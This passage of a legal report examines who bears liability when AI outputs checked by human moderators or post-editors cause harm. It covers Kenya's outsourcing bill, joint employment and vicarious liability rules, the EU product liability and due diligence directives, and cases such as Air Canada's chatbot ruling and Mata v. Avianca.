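While the cases were pending, Kenya's politicians worked on a law that would make the vendor the main defendant. Clause 11 of Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) would require an outsourcing firm to "be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" under the contract of service. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that another company benefited from the work.

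The clause doesn't mention immunity for the client, and a worker could still argue that the client was also an employer. But a court might read "responsible for any claim" to mean that the vendor alone is responsible. The same clause requires the vendor to supply workers' tools even when a third party owns them. The 2023 finding against Meta relied partly on its ownership of the moderators' software, so a client's lawyers could cite this requirement to argue that owning the tools is no longer evidence of who the employer is.

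The bill's supporters say it modernises employment law. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told lawmakers that the old Employment Act assumed workers had an appointment letter and a physical workplace, according to a July 2026 report on allAfrica. The bill extends the definition of an employee to people who work remotely for outsourcing firms, which could help data labellers who currently have no clear status. Its sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, defended it as necessary for Kenya to compete globally, according to Kihaki (2024), in *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*.

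In TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, a commercial lawyer saw Kenya's proposed law as a burden on vendors, warning that its rigid liability rules could deter them. The warning is consistent with the law's text, since a vendor would lose a defence and gain nothing.

*Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that when Sama was sued, it "took its problem to the President". An Italian version of the same investigation, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), reports that in December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that his government had changed the law and nobody could take them to court again. The bill to change the law was then still in the Senate, and its text would make vendors easier to sue.

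A group of tech workers asked the High Court to stop the bill. In their petition, as described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they said Meta and Sama had reportedly lobbied for new laws after losing their appeal. In June 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition as "premature, speculative and legally unsustainable" because a bill is not yet a law (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The workers can presumably challenge it again if it becomes law.

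Otieno and colleagues report that parliament approved amendments to the bill in August 2026. They read the amendments as requiring firms like Sama to answer workers' claims, and in effect releasing Meta and any other company that outsources to Kenya from those claims. It is unclear whether President Ruto has signed the bill. As introduced, it had no rule for cases already in court, and new laws don't normally change the legal consequences of past events without an explicit provision. This may help the existing claimants.

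Sama's case shows the danger for future reviewers that if only the vendor is responsible and it closes, nobody is left to pay. A legislature that wanted to protect both workers and investors could make the vendor the first defendant and the client a guarantor, or require vendors to carry insurance.

Kenya has also considered a change in the other direction. Lawi (2025) described a proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2025, under which foreign companies that have not registered in Kenya could be sued there. The bill would write into law roughly what the courts ruled in Meta's case in 2024.

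### Who counts as the employer

Joint employment means that two companies legally employ the same person at once. The test is usually control, though countries disagree about how much is enough. In the United States, under the labour relations board's 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer only if it exercises substantial direct and immediate control over essential terms of the job, such as pay, hours, hiring, discipline and supervision.

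Under that rule, a platform that sets the content policy and supplies the software has a reasonable chance of avoiding liability, because the vendor hires, pays and disciplines the reviewers. A fixed time per item or a rule on whom the next vendor may hire would be better evidence of control. The Nairobi moderators allege that Meta kept Majorel, the next vendor, from hiring them. If they can prove it, they can argue that Meta controlled hiring.

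A labour case against a company can become moot when the company's contract with a vendor ends. In Texas, workers for the vendor Cognizant, who checked content for YouTube Music, voted for a union in 2023. The National Labor Relations Board held that Google was a joint employer and in January 2024 found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain. Google's contract with Cognizant expired during the appeal, and in early 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed the dispute as moot and set aside the order.

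Under Spanish law, the vendor must be a real business. If it only supplies people and the client runs the work, the arrangement is an illegal transfer of workers. Both companies are then jointly liable for what the workers are owed, and the workers can choose to join the client's permanent staff. The judges in the Barcelona suit have asked for Meta's full contract, which would be useful evidence under a test of this kind.

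The Platform Work Directive requires EU countries to give people who work for a platform through an intermediary the same protection as those the platform hires directly, with joint liability where appropriate. But it covers platforms that organise work, so it would help a labeller on a crowdwork site more than a moderator with an ordinary job at an outsourcing firm.

Joint employment usually makes a company responsible for wages, dismissal and safety, but it could also indirectly affect who is blamed for errors. If a vendor docks a moderator's bonus for the classifier's mistakes, a platform that is a joint employer would share responsibility for the deduction and have a reason to check how the vendor scores moderators.

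### Who pays for a reviewer's carelessness

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a worker's wrongful act even when the employer did nothing wrong. English courts, whose decisions lawyers often cite in Kenya, ask whether the relationship was employment or close to it, and whether the act was closely connected with what the person was authorised to do. Checking a post badly would easily satisfy the second test.

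Vicarious liability is harder to establish when a vendor stands between the organisation and the reviewer. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable for a doctor who had examined its job applicants, because he was in business independently. A freelance post-editor with several clients would probably be treated the same way. The case for vicarious liability is stronger for a moderator who works full time on one platform's posts. In 2005 the Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for a fitter's mate who broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded a factory, and divided liability equally, because both had been entitled to control his work.

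The larger obstacle is that the claim succeeds only if the reviewer did something wrong. A moderator who had ten seconds to judge a threat in an unfamiliar dialect may have taken all the care that time allowed. If so, the moderator was not negligent, and the claim against the platform fails because the job was badly designed.

The injured person would then have to show that the organisation itself was negligent. Under a test set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss it was expected to prevent. With the invented figures from the earlier model, lengthening a check from 10 to 36 seconds costs 5.2 cents an item and prevents 8.3 cents of expected loss, so refusing the extra time would be careless. A company's own tests of its reviewers would be the best evidence, which gives a badly run company a reason not to test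 them.

Other laws often block claims against online platforms. In the United States, Section 230 generally prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of users' posts, and it also protects many good-faith removals. In the EU, a platform loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. A sufficiently precise complaint can give it that knowledge. If a reviewer then checks the post and wrongly leaves it up, the platform loses the protection and may be liable for the mistake.

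### Duties along the supply chain

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their business partners and act on them. Those abuses could include a vendor underpaying moderators or breaking up their union. Even if it doesn't employ the moderators, the company is judged on whether it took appropriate measures to find, prevent and reduce the harm.

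Before the directive applied to anyone, EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Foreign companies are covered if they have €1.5 billion of turnover inside the EU. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. Meta and Google are large enough to remain covered, but a medium-sized publisher or translation group is not.

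The 2024 text gave victims across the EU a common right to claim damages from a company that negligently ignored its duties. The cuts removed that right, which is the change that matters most to reviewers. A moderator must now rely on whatever national law offers. Regulators can still fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Since 2017, French law has required large French companies to publish a plan for preventing abuses by their subsidiaries and subcontractors, and they can owe damages if a failure to do so causes harm. TP, the French parent of the vendor Majorel, is a natural target. The law would not cover an American platform without a large French company in its group.

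The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, has been writing global standards for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference agreed that these should be a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the second round of negotiation for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and usually come into force a year after the second ratification, so no reviewer could have relied on a 2026 convention by December. The standards could eventually help people who label data through online platforms, especially where national law treats them as self-employed. It is less clear that they would help moderators employed by outsourcing firms.

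### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by defective products, whereas the supply-chain rules cover how companies treat people. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

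Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Suppose translation software drops the word "not" from a hospital leaflet, so that it tells patients to take a medicine they were meant to avoid, and a post-editor misses the error. A patient who takes the medicine suffers an injury worth €50,000. If the software was defective, the patient can claim the full €50,000 from its manufacturer, with no deduction for the post-editor's mistake.

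This is the opposite of a liability sponge, at least from the patient's side. The manufacturer may still seek to recover compensation from the post-editor or the agency under national law. It may also argue that the software wasn't defective, because it was sold for use with a professional check and people could reasonably expect only a draft. A stronger warning makes this argument more persuasive, so the post-editor's role could still protect the manufacturer.

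A deploying organisation counts as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, sells it under its own name or substantially changes it. A social network that built its own classifier could qualify, but a newspaper that subscribes to a chatbot probably wouldn't.

The bigger limit is the kind of harm the directive covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. The preamble also rules out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, and states that information is not a product.

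| Harm from an AI error | Could the directive help? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured after translation software drops "not" from a leaflet | Possibly, if the software was defective |
| A reader falls ill after following false advice in an AI-written article | Doubtful, because the article is information |
| A seller loses income when a classifier wrongly closes an account | No, the loss is only financial |
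| A classifier removes more posts in one dialect than in another | No, discrimination alone doesn't count |
| A mistranslated manual wrecks a factory's pump | No, the pump is professional property |
| A false article ruins someone's reputation | No, unless it causes a recognised psychological injury |

In 2021, under the directive's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed newspaper with wrong health advice is not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

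A claimant harmed by a chatbot's advice would argue that the software that wrote it is a defective product. The chatbot's maker would argue that the harm came from information rather than a product. No court can have settled this yet under the new directive, and the answer will determine how much the directive helps people harmed by written content.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that someone had used AI carelessly. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

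The withdrawal of the proposed EU AI Liability Directive matters less for content that a person reviews. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision, because the damage could be traced to that person. A moderator who clicks "keep" on a classifier's suggestion may count as the person who made the decision. If so, an organisation could have avoided the directive's presumption of causality by adding a reviewer, even one who had no time to disagree.

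### Whether a court has divided the blame

No court appears to have divided damages for an AI error between an organisation and a reviewer it had hired to check the output. The best-known rulings involve either no reviewer or someone in a different role.

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. No employee had checked the answer before the passenger read it, so no employee could share the blame.

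Lawyers who file cases invented by AI are partly comparable to human reviewers, because they are supposed to check what they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after one lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and the other had signed the filing. The judge made all three liable for the whole fine and did not divide it according to blame. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, but did not punish their large firm, which had warned its staff about AI and had acted reasonably. The two outcomes suggest that an organisation's precautions can affect whether it is punished, but these were penalties for misleading a court, and the lawyers had far more authority over their work than a moderator has.

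If a content case did reach judgment, English law would let the judge divide the loss in a "just and equitable" way, considering each party's responsibility. Suppose a victim wins $100,000, and the judge puts 70 per cent on the platform, 20 per cent on the vendor and 10 per cent on the reviewer. The victim can normally collect everything from the platform. The platform can then claim $20,000 from the vendor, which may be insolvent, and $10,000 from the reviewer. That $10,000 is more than three years' pay for a moderator in Nairobi on $230 a month.

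Employers seldom try to recover the cost of a mistake from the worker who made it, but the law has sometimes allowed it. In 1957 Britain's House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had carelessly reversed into a fellow worker, his own father, had to reimburse the company for the compensation it had paid. German courts now protect employees from the cost of slight mistakes and usually split the cost of ordinary negligence between employee and employer. In France an employee generally owes the employer nothing unless they meant to harm it. These protections are for employees, so a freelance post-editor who has signed an indemnity doesn't have them.
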